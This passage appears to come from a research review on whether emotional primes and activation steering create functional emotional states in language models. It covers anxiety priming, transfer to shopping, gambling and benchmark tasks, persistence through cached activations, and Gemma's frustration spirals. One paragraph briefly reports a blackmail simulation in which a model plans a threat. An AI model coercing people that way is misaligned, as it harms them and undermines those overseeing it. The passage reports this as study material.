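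The researcher has to choose which states to include in the equation before she sees the behaviour. A defender of the functional-state account could reply that the ambush also made the model angry, and that adding an anger reading would bring c down to zero. That may be right, but with enough readings, the "state" will include everything that distinguishes one prime from the other, and c will be zero whether or not the account is true.

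Poor measurement can also make the wording appear to have an effect of its own. Suppose she had used a questionnaire, and both strong stories had scored 67, although the internal variable was 5 after the ambush story and 3 after the biopsy story. On the savings task, the model would keep 70 per cent safe after the ambush story and 58 per cent after the biopsy story. Because the questionnaire scores were equal, the equation would attribute the 12-point gap to the wording, although the state caused all of it.

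A result of c = 0 would not prove the functional-state account either. The short form of the text-imitation formula already assumes that the exact words add nothing once z is known, so a model that only inferred that the writer was frightened could also produce c = 0. A persona shift would produce a nonzero c if the two stories evoked characters who were equally anxious but differed in other traits.

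### Changing the state while the text stays the same

Researchers can separate the effects of an internal state from those of the words by steering the model while keeping the text fixed. Observation alone cannot do this, because the same text always produces the same activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses steering to study self-reports, and Berg and Kaiser used it to study choices.

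In one experiment, researchers had models describe two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, without steering. They then ran the finished text through the model again and steered it by adding a positive or negative vector only during the passages about one zone. The positive vector was based on states including relief and serenity, and the negative one on states including distress and dread. At the end, with the steering off, the model chose a zone to continue in. The text was identical in every condition, and only the cache, the stored results of the model's earlier processing, differed.

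In five of the seven models, the more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured that zone. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects. When the models were asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in all five. Most models could still repeat their passages accurately, so the steering had changed how they valued the zone more than what they remembered about it. With the wording held constant, b in the equation is above zero, which is evidence that a state can be a cause.

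The effect was nearly absent in OLMo's base model and appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse replies. If the link between feeling and choice were only a regularity of human text, it should already be strong after pretraining. The vector was almost the same before and after post-training, so post-training seems to have made the model act on a representation it had already learned in pretraining. This fits a functional emotional state, but also a persona account in which post-training builds an Assistant with preferences. The experiment did not use an anxious prime, and the vector represents good and bad feeling in general.

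Evidence from differently worded primes is more limited. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) compared emotional openings written by people with openings written by a model, and Qwen3-14B answered medical questions about equally well after both. This is consistent with c = 0, but the emotional openings had only a modest effect on accuracy, so differences in wording had little room to matter.

### Who is anxious in the prime

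A researcher could write the ambush as a news report about a stranger, as the user's own experience, or as something that has just happened to the model. Text imitation predicts the smallest effect for the news report, because reporters usually write calmly about other people's fear, and the largest when the model is the victim, because it would then be writing the victim's words. The persona-shift account predicts the same order, but because a user's distress can draw the Assistant out of its role, while a story that makes the model the victim gives it a new one.

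On the functional-state account, who the story is about matters only through its effect on the state active when the model answers. A news report and a user's account should have the same effects if they leave the model in the same state, but they may well leave it in different ones. Sofroniew and colleagues found that in sentences about two people in different moods, a later mention of one person brought back that person's emotion and not the other's. A stranger's fear could therefore be strongly active during the story and gone by the time of the questionnaire.

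Existing results differ on whether it matters who has the experience. In Ferrara's models, first-person sentences about pain raised the pain reading about twice as much as the same sentences in the third person. But Berg and Kaiser rewrote the zone visits so that a person called Maya made them, and steering her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. It also changed the models' predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a property of the zone. If anxious primes work in the same way, an ambush might make a road seem dangerous without making the model anxious about anything else.

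### Danger without emotional words

A maintenance log could record that cabin pressure is falling, the radio is dead and eleven minutes of oxygen remain, without any emotional words or a frightened narrator. People who write like this are usually calm professionals, so the text-imitation account predicts that the log will raise the model's anxiety only slightly, or even lower it. The persona-shift account also predicts little change, because technical material tends to keep models close to the Assistant persona. If the model has a functional state that responds to danger, the log should have about as much effect as a tearful account of the same emergency.

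Sofroniew and colleagues have shown that emotion vectors respond to the situation a text describes as well as to emotion words. Twelve of their test messages evoked an emotion without naming it, and the vectors picked out the intended one. In one message, someone was breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone was almost dead. In another case, the anger vector's activation rose as the model considered a request for features that would keep young, low-income players spending on a game of chance. These results only measure activations, however, and most of the messages came from a user who plainly needed help. Nobody seems to have tested whether a flat description of danger changes answers on an unrelated task. Peiris's account predicts the same activations, because the log describes a situation with few options left.

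### When human writing and human behaviour disagree

Suppose novels and advice columns portray frightened people as quick to give in when they bargain, while in experiments anxious volunteers bargain as hard as calm ones. Text imitation predicts that an anxious prime will make the model give in. The persona explanation predicts the same, because the model learned its characters from the same writing. So does the most plausible form of the functional-state account, because the emotion vectors come from pretraining on human text.

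This test is therefore good at showing whether a model resembles people or their stories about themselves, but poor at separating the three explanations. It would be more interesting if the model bargained as hard as the volunteers, contrary to everything it had read. Its state might then be changing how it processes the offer, in the way that fear changes people's attention. Goldenberg and Gross want to see changes of that kind before they call the state an emotion. The human experiment would have to be newer than the model's training data, so that the model could not have read the results.

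### Behaviour with no human counterpart

An anxious prime might also change behavior that has no human counterpart. For example, the model could call the same software tool five times or add a reminder that it is an AI to every sentence. Text imitation does not explain changes that human writing does not describe. A persona shift could explain the reminders, because nervous machines appear in fiction and cautious chatbots in transcripts, but it would hardly explain the repeated calls. A functional state could produce either change if post-training had linked it to the model's own habits. But saying that the state acts "as an emotion would" does not specify which habits, so this account could more easily explain such a result afterward than predict it.

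Examples that clearly separate the three explanations are hard to find. Deleting someone's photographs while in pain looks odd, but people do lash out when they are hurt, and human writing contains many examples of it. An experimenter would also need a neutral prime of the same length as a control.

| Test | Text imitation | Persona shift | Functional state | Accounts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
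| Anxiety questionnaire after an anxious prime | Score rises | Score rises | Score rises | **All three** |
| Two differently worded primes, equal anxiety reading | Difference remains where the story bears on the task | Difference remains if the primes evoke different characters | No difference on any unrelated task | **Text imitation and persona shift**, in most cases |
| State changed, text unchanged | Answers change only if the network computes something like z | Answers change if the character moves | Answers change on many tasks | **Persona shift and functional state** |
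| Anxious person is a stranger, the user or the model | Smallest for the stranger, largest for the model | Smallest for the stranger, largest for the model | Effect follows the reading while the model answers | **Text imitation and persona shift** |
| Danger described in flat, technical prose | Little change, or calmer answers | Little change | Same effect as an emotional account of equal danger | **Text imitation and persona shift** |
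| Human writing contradicts measured human behaviour | Follows the writing | Follows the writing | Probably follows the writing | **All three** |
| Change with no human counterpart | Not expected | Only changes that suit an AI character | Possible, but not predicted in detail | None |

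## Transfer: does one prime change unrelated tasks?

According to the functional-state account, a single internal variable affects many tasks. One way to test this is to give a model an anxious prime and then an unrelated task. Researchers have tried this with grocery shopping, gambling games, exam questions and moral judgements. Some found large effects and others almost none.

### Near and far transfer

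Near transfer is a prime's effect on a task similar to the one first used to detect that effect. If a trauma narrative raises a model's score on one anxiety questionnaire, it will probably raise the score on another, because both ask about tension and worry. Ben-Zion et al. and Coda-Forno et al. used different questionnaires, and anxious texts raised the scores on both. Far transfer is an effect on a task that shares neither the prime's subject nor its vocabulary, such as choosing groceries after reading about an ambush.

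Near transfer, like any rise in a questionnaire score, cannot help decide between the three explanations. Far transfer doesn't help much either if the later task is emotional, because a model that writes a gloomier poem after an ambush story may only be continuing in the same tone. The explanations start to make different predictions when the task has no emotional content. A general anxious state should still change the answers, while text imitation should change them only if frightened people write differently about that subject, and a persona shift only if the new character would handle the task differently.

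These experiments need neutral control texts as much as the questionnaire studies did. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' test of social bias, neutral texts increased biased answers about as much as anxious ones did.

### Shopping after a trauma narrative

The largest effects come from a simulated shopping trip. In *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making* (2025), Ben-Zion and co-authors had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet buy groceries on budgets of $27, $54 and $108, before and after reading traumatic narratives. They ran the task 2,250 times and scored the nutritional quality of each basket. After the narratives, the average score fell by 0.081 to 0.126 points, a statistically significant drop for every model and budget.

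Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was between −1.07 and −2.05, which is very large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average basket after a trauma narrative was less healthy than 86 to 98 per cent of the baskets before it. But d can be large even when the food changes little, because a model that repeats the same shopping task can fill much the same basket each time. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of only 0.04 to 0.12 points, so even a modest change in the average produces a large d.

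A single anxious state could produce this result if it made the model give less weight to nutrition, but imitation of human writing could produce it just as easily. Novels and magazine articles often show upset people eating ice cream, and the researchers themselves describe the effect of stress on consumer choices as well known. The shopping task is therefore connected to the ambush prime, because people associate unhealthy food with distress. A better test would use a purchase that people don't associate with anxiety, such as printer paper.

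The abstract compares shopping before and after the narratives and mentions no neutral text. A long passage on any subject might have made the baskets less healthy, for instance by drawing the model's attention away from the shopping instructions. This is plausible because shopping agents are easy to influence. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic online shop and found that the agents' choices shifted substantially and predictably. The passage about two-chamber legislatures used as a control in the GPT-4 questionnaire study would work here too.

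### Learning from wins and losses

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card from decks A and B pays $100 and every card from C and D pays $50, but the penalties in A and B are so large that those decks lose money in the long run. Players have to discover this by trial and error, and their mood seems to affect how quickly they do. In a 2008 experiment by De Vries, Holland and Witteman, happy players' gains rose sharply early in the game, while sad players' gains rose more gradually.

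Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had four small open models play the game: gpt-oss-20B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. To induce an emotion, such as being very angry, they asked a model to imagine a scene that would make it feel that way and describe it in about 100 words without naming the emotion. They then put this text into the conversation as the model's own answer to "How are you feeling right now?"

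Each model played under three set-ups. In Query, it saw a list of its past draws. In ReAct, it wrote brief reasoning before each draw. In Reflexion, it kept a note on strategy and revised it during the game. Each model played 18 games for every combination of set-up and emotional condition.

On average, the induced emotions made no stable difference. Ho and colleagues focused on anger, not anxiety, because the angry texts were strongly emotional and the most consistent. They compared angry and unprimed players on four measures in each of the 12 combinations of model and set-up. Only two of the 48 differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

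This is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. With 18 matched pairs of games, a standard test needs an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Angry players also finished with less money than unprimed ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, including all nine that involved a Llama or Qwen model. Ho and colleagues call the differences inconsistent in size and direction. That is true of gpt-oss-20B, but the other three models' results look more like a small harmful effect that 18 pairs were too few to confirm. Even if the harm is real, anger may not have caused it, because the unprimed players had no story in their context.

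Anger had clearer effects in particular combinations:

- **Sticking with a bad strategy.** With Reflexion, when gpt-oss-20B had done badly in the first 20 rounds, it recovered less in the next 20 if it was angry.
- **Trying fewer decks.** With Query, both Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten rounds when angry (d = −0.85 and −0.87). Qwen2.5 7B also settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier (d = −1.29).
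- **Trying more decks.** With the same set-up, anger made gpt-oss-20B and Llama explore slightly more (d = 0.33 and 0.56).

None of these changes in exploration reliably led to better or worse choices later. Imitation of human writing might explain a gambler who angrily sticks to a losing strategy, but it is less clear why it would make another angry gambler try more decks. An internal state could have opposite effects in two models if each had learned to act on it differently, but then researchers could not predict what a model would do from knowing that it was angry.

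It is also unclear whether the players were in an angry state. To check the induction, Ho and colleagues had models rate the stories for pleasantness and arousal, but told them to rate the emotion expressed in the text, not their own. Three human readers also identified the intended emotion in about 95 per cent of 80 stories. These checks show that the stories were angry, but showing that the model's state had changed would require a measurement taken while it was playing.

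An earlier result on exploration comes from the two-armed bandit, a simpler game in which the player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, either exploiting the one that has paid better so far or exploring the other. In the first version of Coda-Forno and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-3.5 explored more and earned less after reading anxious texts than after reading happy ones. The main text of the later version, which covers twelve models, omits the experiment, though Ho and colleagues still cite it as evidence that anxiety increases exploration.

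Since the comparison was with happy texts, those texts may have caused the difference. Coda-Forno and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 generally performed best after neutral texts. The human evidence doesn't clearly support the result either. One study they cite, by Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2022), linked a lasting tendency towards bodily symptoms of anxiety with less directed exploration, which means deliberately trying the option one knows least about. A model that imitated such people accurately would presumably explore less. A model that chose more erratically would also appear to explore more, so GPT-3.5 may have been imitating confused choices rather than deliberate exploration.

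### Questions with a right answer

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* has the broadest test of ordinary abilities. The researchers put an emotional sentence before each question in six benchmarks, covering arithmetic, medicine, general reasoning, reading comprehension, everyday knowledge and social situations. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, each five to eight words long, for six emotions. One sentence for fear was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The main models were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

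Accuracy hardly changed in most cases. The table shows results for the arithmetic benchmark, which the researchers also ran on a gpt-oss model. For the last column, they paraphrased the question and gave it a fearful framing.

| Model | No emotion | Fearful sentence | Angry sentence | Fearful framing, question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97% | 95.07% | 94.77% | 92.80% |
| gpt-oss | 94.67% | 93.33% | 92.87% | 90.75% |
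| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | 94.69% | 94.62% | 92.12% |
| Qwen3 | 93.93% | 94.01% | 93.78% | 89.84% |

The fearful sentence changed accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, while accuracy on the paraphrased questions was 2 to 4 points below the baseline. Changes varied most on the social-situations benchmark, where the same emotion could help one model and harm another. If the models are imitating human text, the effects should be larger there, because frightened people interpret other people's intentions differently but do arithmetic in much the same way. The effects should also have a consistent direction, but the researchers did not find one.

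These results are weak evidence for or against a functional state. A seven-word sentence is a much weaker prime than a 300-word trauma narrative, and it expresses the user's fear, which the Assistant need not share. The baseline had no added sentence, so a neutral one might have caused the same small changes.

The researchers then trained a small network to choose the most helpful emotion for each question. It did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five benchmarks they tried, and usually better. They conclude that emotional wording carries a weak signal whose value depends on the question. A general state of fear would be an unlikely source of such a signal, because it should push the model in much the same direction on similar questions. Choosing among six neutral sentences might also help, but the researchers compared the network only with fixed emotional sentences and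 with no added sentence.

### Pretending to be afraid and steering towards fear

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compares how two ways of inducing emotions in a model affect the same decisions. In the first, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a person feeling an emotion such as fear, and listed things such a person might express. In the second, they steered the model at two layers with an emotion vector built from short texts labeled by emotion, and put no emotional text in the prompt.

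The role-play instruction and steering both differ from the usual prime, such as a trauma narrative, which does not tell the model to play a role. But the comparison is useful because the instruction openly asks for role play, while steering leaves the prompt's wording unchanged.

Most of the results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the main gambling task, the model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30 to 70 per cent chance of a larger prize. The gamble's expected value (the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it) was 5 to 15 per cent above or below the sure sum. Without any induced emotion, the model almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. The table compares the effects of both methods with findings from studies of people.

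| Decision | Emotion | People | Told to pretend | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum or gamble | Fear | Gamble less | Almost never gambles, whatever the odds | Gambles less, but still responds to the odds |
| Known 50–50 odds or unknown odds | Sadness | Avoid unknown odds less | Avoids them slightly more | Avoids them less |
| How wrong an act is | Disgust | Harsher, though researchers dispute this | Harsher | Harsher |
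| Judging someone after a stereotyped cue | Anger | Rely more on the stereotype | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| How much help to give a welfare recipient | Anger | Less | No consistent change | More |
| How much help to give a welfare recipient | Sadness | More | No consistent change | More |

The comparison closest to anxiety is the effect of fear on gambling. Both methods made the model more cautious, though to very different degrees. The steering result is perhaps the strongest evidence here that a state can change an unemotional choice, because the prompt had no frightened narrator to imitate. The welfare result weakens any claim that the vectors work like human emotions, since steering towards either anger or sadness made the model more generous. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger vector may mix anger at a person with moral outrage.

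The models' written reasoning shows how differently the two methods work. In one example, Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B $100 today or $105 tomorrow. It said it was indifferent when no emotion was induced, but chose the $100 when either method was used to induce fear. When told to pretend, it noted that the user wanted it to act afraid and reasoned that frightened people want security. When steered, it wrote that it was shaking and repeatedly lost track of the question before answering. The two cases could not be distinguished from the choices alone, and the steered model may have chosen the $100 as much from confusion as from fear.

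Another example looks like text imitation, with each step written out in the model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B was asked which of two actions was morally better. One would certainly save one life, and the other had a 25 per cent chance of saving five and a 75 per cent chance of saving three. The second saves more lives whatever happens. When told to pretend to be afraid, the model reasoned that a frightened person would prefer certainty and chose the first. It applied a common belief about fear to a case where a frightened person would have no reason to make that choice.

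Tak and colleagues compared both methods with a model that had no induced emotion. To separate the effect of fear from the effect of pretending, they would also need to tell the model to pretend to be a calm person. For steering, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same size.

### What a patchy pattern means

A strong general state should affect most decisions, but these experiments do not show that. Perhaps no such state exists, and a prime changes a choice only when human writing connects the emotion with that choice. Or the state may exist, but some tasks are too easy for it to affect.

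An anxious state could go unnoticed on tasks that a model nearly always gets right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that anxiety halves both the odds of solving a sum correctly and the odds of taking a gamble. If the calm model solves the sum 99 per cent of the time, the odds fall from 99:1 to 49.5:1, and the model still gets it right 98 per cent of the time. If the calm model gambles half the time, the same change reduces the share of gambles from 50 to 33 per cent. The effect inside the model is the same in both cases, but the change in the results is about 17 times larger for gambling. If the model always gives its most likely answer, as in the benchmark study, the sum shows no effect.

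This could explain why accuracy in arithmetic hardly changed, since the models already solved about 95 per cent of the problems. It also fits the grocery result, as a shopper has many acceptable baskets to choose from. It does not explain the lack of clear effects in the Iowa Gambling Task, where most players were far from perfect and could have improved or got worse. Random variation between games is a better explanation there. Qwen2.5 7B with ReAct is a separate case, because it scored exactly zero on every measure in all 18 unprimed games. It was probably following a fixed pattern and hardly responding to the game, so a prime was unlikely to affect it.

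The experiments also differ in whose emotion the prompt describes, the length of the text, and the models and tasks. If a trauma narrative changes what a model puts in a shopping basket but a short angry sentence doesn't change its answer to an arithmetic problem, we can't tell which difference is responsible. The results so far count against a strong emotional state that affects nearly every decision. They are compatible with a weaker state that changes close decisions, and also with text imitation, which predicts effects in many of the same cases.

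### A design that could decide

A better experiment would use the same set of primes before many tasks and predict all the effects from one measured state. A researcher could write 12 anxious texts on different subjects, all equally long and about the same kind of narrator, with neutral, sad and angry texts as controls. She could then choose ten tasks with no emotional content, such as picking a parcel service. Each task should offer a choice that the unprimed model makes about half the time and that an ordinary instruction can change. Otherwise, a prime might have no effect only because the model's choice is hard to shift.

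Before looking at any choices, she measures the model's anxiety with a probe just before it answers. If one state is responsible, each task should have a fixed sensitivity to it, and the effects should follow a simple rule:

effect(prime, task) = sensitivity(task) × state(prime)

Here the state is the rise in the anxiety reading compared with a neutral text. The effect is the change in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a choice, so halving the odds is the same size of effect however likely the choice was at first. The table shows the rule's predictions for three primes and three tasks, with sensitivities of −0.4, −0.2 and +0.1.

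| Prime (invented numbers) | State | Takes an even gamble | Picks the cheaper parcel service | Tries an unfamiliar tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash | 3 | −1.2 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Eviction notice | 2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Night before an exam | 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The effects differ in size from row to row, but their proportions are the same, so one row is enough to predict the others. In the full experiment, 12 primes and ten tasks give 120 effects, and the rule has only ten unknown sensitivities, one for each task. The researcher could estimate these from six of the primes and then predict the 60 effects of the other six before looking at them.

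If the predictions held, then once the model's anxiety state was known, the wording of the primes would not help predict its behaviour on any of the ten tasks. If the eviction notice lowered the log-odds of gambling by 1.6, the model would gamble 17 per cent of the time rather than the predicted 31 per cent. The extra effect would suggest that the notice's subject, money, mattered separately from anxiety.

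Accurate predictions would still not rule out text imitation, because a mixture of frightened and calm writers can produce similar proportions. The researcher could test for this by asking models from other developers to forecast how frightened people would choose on each task, as Schulz and Scheuber did for questionnaire scores. If the forecasts matched the sensitivities, imitation could explain the results. The informative tasks are those where the forecasts show no difference between frightened and calm people but the model's choices still follow its anxiety reading. If the cause were a persona shift, the model's position on the Assistant Axis, with calmness removed, should explain its choices better than the anxiety reading does.

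Nobody appears to have run this experiment. The first version of Coda-Forno and colleagues' study came closest, since it tested one model, GPT-3.5, on an anxiety questionnaire, the bandit game and a test of bias. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 write 30 more texts of varying strength and compared each text's questionnaire score with its effect on bias, but not with its effect on the bandit game.

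## Persistence: does the effect outlast the prime?

When psychologists frighten a volunteer with a story, the story ends before the test begins, so any effect on the test must come from something the volunteer still carries, such as a mood or a memory. A language model usually has the whole story in its context during the test. GPT-4 still had it there when its anxiety score only partly returned to baseline after the relaxation texts. A lasting effect is therefore easy to produce in a model, and it is weaker evidence of a lasting internal state than it would be in a person.

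### Three ways for an effect to last

Suppose a model reads the ambush narrative, comments on it and then helps with a spreadsheet for ten turns. Asked how tense it is, it gives a higher rating than a model that has worked only on the spreadsheet. Three mechanisms could produce the difference:

1. Re-reading: the narrative is still in the context, and the model draws on it again when it answers.
2. Feedback: the model's own anxious replies are in the context too, and each one makes the next more likely to be anxious.
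3. Carried state: the narrative changed the model's activations for the text that came after it, including the spreadsheet turns, and those activations affect the answer.

Several of these can operate at once. Only a carried state resembles persistence in animals as Anderson and Adolphs describe it, in which a state outlasts its cause. Even a carried state might not be an emotion, because the activations might only preserve the fact that the user is a soldier.

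### Why a model does not need to carry a mood

For each token, every layer computes a key and a value, and the program stores both. The value is the information that later tokens receive from that token. The newest token supplies a query, and the match between this query and each stored key sets the attention weight of that key's token.

The word "ambush" in the first message is therefore as available at turn 20 as at turn 1, because nothing in the operation makes old text fade with time. The attention weights add up to one, so in a long conversation the narrative shares them with more text, but a question about tension may still match the narrative far better than it matches thousands of tokens of spreadsheet formulas. A model could answer the spreadsheet questions exactly as an unprimed model would and still rate itself as tense when asked.

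The same text always produces the same keys and values, so a carried state can consist only of keys and values that the network computed for later text while the narrative was in the context.

### The same party after good times and bad

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether an emotional opening affects the activations for identical later words. In their prompt, a user has been married for ten years and things have lately been either "really hard" or "really good". The rest of the message is the same in both versions. The user says the couple are throwing a big anniversary party with close friends and live music, and asks for advice.

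At the word "hard" or "good", the readings for "happy" differed most in the early layers, which respond to the emotional tone of individual words. During the shared text about the party, the early layers showed almost no difference, but the late layers showed a small one for most of the passage. It became much larger just before the reply, where the model was probably preparing to congratulate one couple and be careful with the other.

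The difference carries over, but only across a very short stretch of text. The opening is also relevant to the party and to the advice the user wants, whereas an ambush is irrelevant to a spreadsheet.

In longer transcripts, the vectors' activation changed with what the model was doing at that point. In the blackmail simulation, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" vector became less active when Alex turned from planning the threat to answering a friendly email from the chief executive, although the earlier events were still in the context. The "angry" vector was active while the model considered the request to keep low-income players spending, weaker during the refusal, and much weaker in the closing offer of other help. The researchers suggest that refusing may have resolved an emotional tension. A simpler explanation is that representing anger doesn't help the model predict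 a polite closing sentence.

### The search for a lasting state

These vectors might miss a mood because the researchers built them from stories that display an emotion. So Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a classifier to recognise a speaker's underlying emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker showed it. They generated dialogues in which a preamble gave a character one of 15 emotions, trained the classifier on the activations during that character's turns, and tested it on a held-out tenth of the data.

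| What the character does | Emotion identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |
| (Guessing at random) | 6.7% |

These figures are weaker evidence of a lasting state than they appear, because the classifier failed on a large collection of natural documents. The passages with the strongest readings had little discernible emotional content, and readings were very low overall. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

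Of the five, the neutral-topic dialogues are the closest to a model doing an unrelated task after an anxious prime. They gave the lowest accuracy, but it was still almost six times chance. However, the preamble had described the character's emotion, so the model may have recovered it by attending to that description rather than by maintaining a mood.

The failure does not rule out a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues mention two forms that their method would have missed. The network could represent the state nonlinearly, in a pattern that does not correspond to a single direction. Or the state could be implicit in the keys and values, where attention can retrieve it when needed.

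### Is persistence the wrong requirement?

Based on these results, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that it may be a mistake to treat persistence as a key property of emotional states in transformers, the networks used in nearly all current language models. A brain sustains a state through continuing neural activity and chemicals that change how neurons respond. A transformer can instead look up earlier text whenever it is relevant, so a model that seems worried throughout a conversation may be reconstructing the worry at each step.

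The argument is sound about constant activation. If an emotion is whatever plays a certain causal role, it doesn't have to be active all the time. A model that reconstructed fear from the context whenever fear mattered, and then acted on it, would behave like one whose fear had stayed active.

But if a model recalls the prime only when it matters, the effect is closer to a grudge than a bad mood. A bad mood makes someone curt even with a shop assistant who had nothing to do with the cause, while a grudge shows only when the old quarrel comes up. An ambush narrative would then change later answers mainly where the ambush was relevant to them, which the text-imitation account also predicts. This would fit the patchy results on unrelated tasks, but it would leave very little for the word "state" to explain.

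Transformers can carry information forward. Besides the small difference in the party example, Berg and Kaiser's two-zone experiment found that stored keys and values from the steered passages changed the models' later choice. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether an anxious prime has a comparable effect, with activations computed after the prime changing later answers even when the model can no longer attend to the prime itself.

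### Gemma and repeated rejection

The clearest published case of emotion building up over a conversation involves frustration, not anxiety, and the conversations don't begin with a story. In March 2026, Soligo and colleagues gave nine models tasks and rejected their answers over several turns. In the harshest version, they used an impossible number puzzle and falsely stated in the prompt that it had a solution. One such puzzle was to reach exactly 156 with 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 on the way. The user answered each attempt with something like "No, that's not right", seven times in all.

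Claude Sonnet 4 scored the strongest expression of negative emotion in each answer from 0 to 10. Trying many approaches did not by itself count as negative emotion. GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of the answers. Its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.79, and 78 per cent were within one point of Claude's.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or more in over 70 per cent of the eight-turn conversations. Every model outside Google's Gemma and related Gemini families did so in less than 1 per cent. Gemma's mean score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. At the top of the scale, it produced capital letters and rows of crying emojis instead of coherent sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash became harshly self-critical but stayed coherent. In conversations that began with ordinary user requests, no model scored 5 or more until the third turn.

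The scoring was imperfect. One answer from OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 5 apparently because a passage about Android's text settings contained the word "unbearable". Such errors could explain a few high scores in the families that usually scored low, but they could hardly explain a gap between 1 and 70 per cent.

Three control experiments on the number puzzles help to separate re-reading from feedback:

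| Version of the conversation | Mean score | Answers scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections, with the model's replies visible | 1.5, rising to 5.5 at turn 8 | About 80% by turn 5 |
| "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejections | Flat at about 1.7 | Almost none |
| Rejections, with earlier replies replaced by a placeholder | 1.7, rising to 3.4 | About 14% by turn 5 |
| Whole history quoted in a single user message | 5.7 at turn 8 | 77% at turn 8 |

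Scores stayed flat when the user just told the model to go on, so the length of the conversation did not produce the distress. Rejections raised the mean score by 4 points when the model could see its own replies and by 1.7 points when it could not. Seeing its own replies therefore seems to account for more than half of the rise. The rejections stayed in the context throughout, so rereading them as they accumulated is enough to explain the rest.

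However, the placeholder removed the failed calculations along with the emotional wording, so the model no longer had a record of how often it had gone wrong. To isolate the effect of the emotional wording, a researcher would keep every calculation and delete only sentences such as "I am deeply frustrated".

In the single-message version, where the model's earlier replies were quotations in the user's message, the model became just as distressed as when those replies were its own turns in a chat. One would expect this if the distress passes from one reply to the next through the text alone.

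### Where Gemma's distress comes from, and a remedy

To find the cause, Soligo and colleagues compared the finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo with their base models. Base models aren't trained to chat, so the researchers took 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies, cut them off partway, had Claude paraphrase them and asked all six models to continue them. They made one cut 20 tokens into the reply, before any emotion had appeared, and another where the first emotional phrase began. For the replies to text questions, they used only the later cut.

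The three base models behaved much alike. On the number puzzles, none had a mean score above 1.5. On the text questions, 14 per cent of base OLMo's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 8 per cent for base Gemma and 5 per cent for base Qwen. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. From the neutral starting point, the post-trained Gemma became highly frustrated in 6 per cent of continuations, compared with 2 per cent for its base model and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

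The simplest text-imitation account has trouble explaining this. If the distress were only a prediction of how human text continues after repeated failure, families with similar base models should show similar amounts of it. Post-training seems to have shaped how each Assistant responds to rejection, as expected under the persona-shift account. A functional state could also explain the difference if post-training made that state easier to trigger in Gemma. Soligo and colleagues do not choose between internal states, role play and learned patterns of frustrated writing.

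Reassurance in the prompt helped only partly. When told that it was naturally calm and that finding a puzzle impossible also counted as a win, Gemma had a mean score of 2 in three-turn conversations, down from 4.3, but 10.5 per cent of its answers still scored 5 or more. Fine-tuning on examples of calm answers did not help, and one version made matters slightly worse. It also made the answers longer, which may have left more room for emotional remarks.

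Direct preference optimisation worked much better. The researchers used 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated answer to the same number puzzle. High-frustration answers fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent on average across all the tests, including those unrelated to numbers, and performance on mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks did not drop. Measurements in the middle layers suggested that the training had reduced the internal signs of emotion as well as its expression.

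The treated model could avoid a spiral but could not reliably recover once it was in one. Soligo and colleagues took extremely frustrated replies, removed the last 200 tokens and let the models finish them. The treated Gemma's continuations still scored 5 or more in 38 per cent of cases, about as often as the base model's, and no model consistently recovered. Of all the results, this one best fits the text-imitation explanation, because half a page of agitated text in the model's own voice strongly suggests an agitated ending.

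### Replies that lead to a model's own habits

Feedback can also take a conversation somewhere that has little to do with its opening. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They converted every response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and removed the part due to the topic.

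The conversations began in similar regions and then separated. Each model's final responses formed a cluster, and the distance to the nearest other model's cluster was greater than the cluster's own spread. The pattern held when the copies had no sides to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. When different models debated each other, some, including Claude Haiku, pulled their partners strongly towards their own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence.

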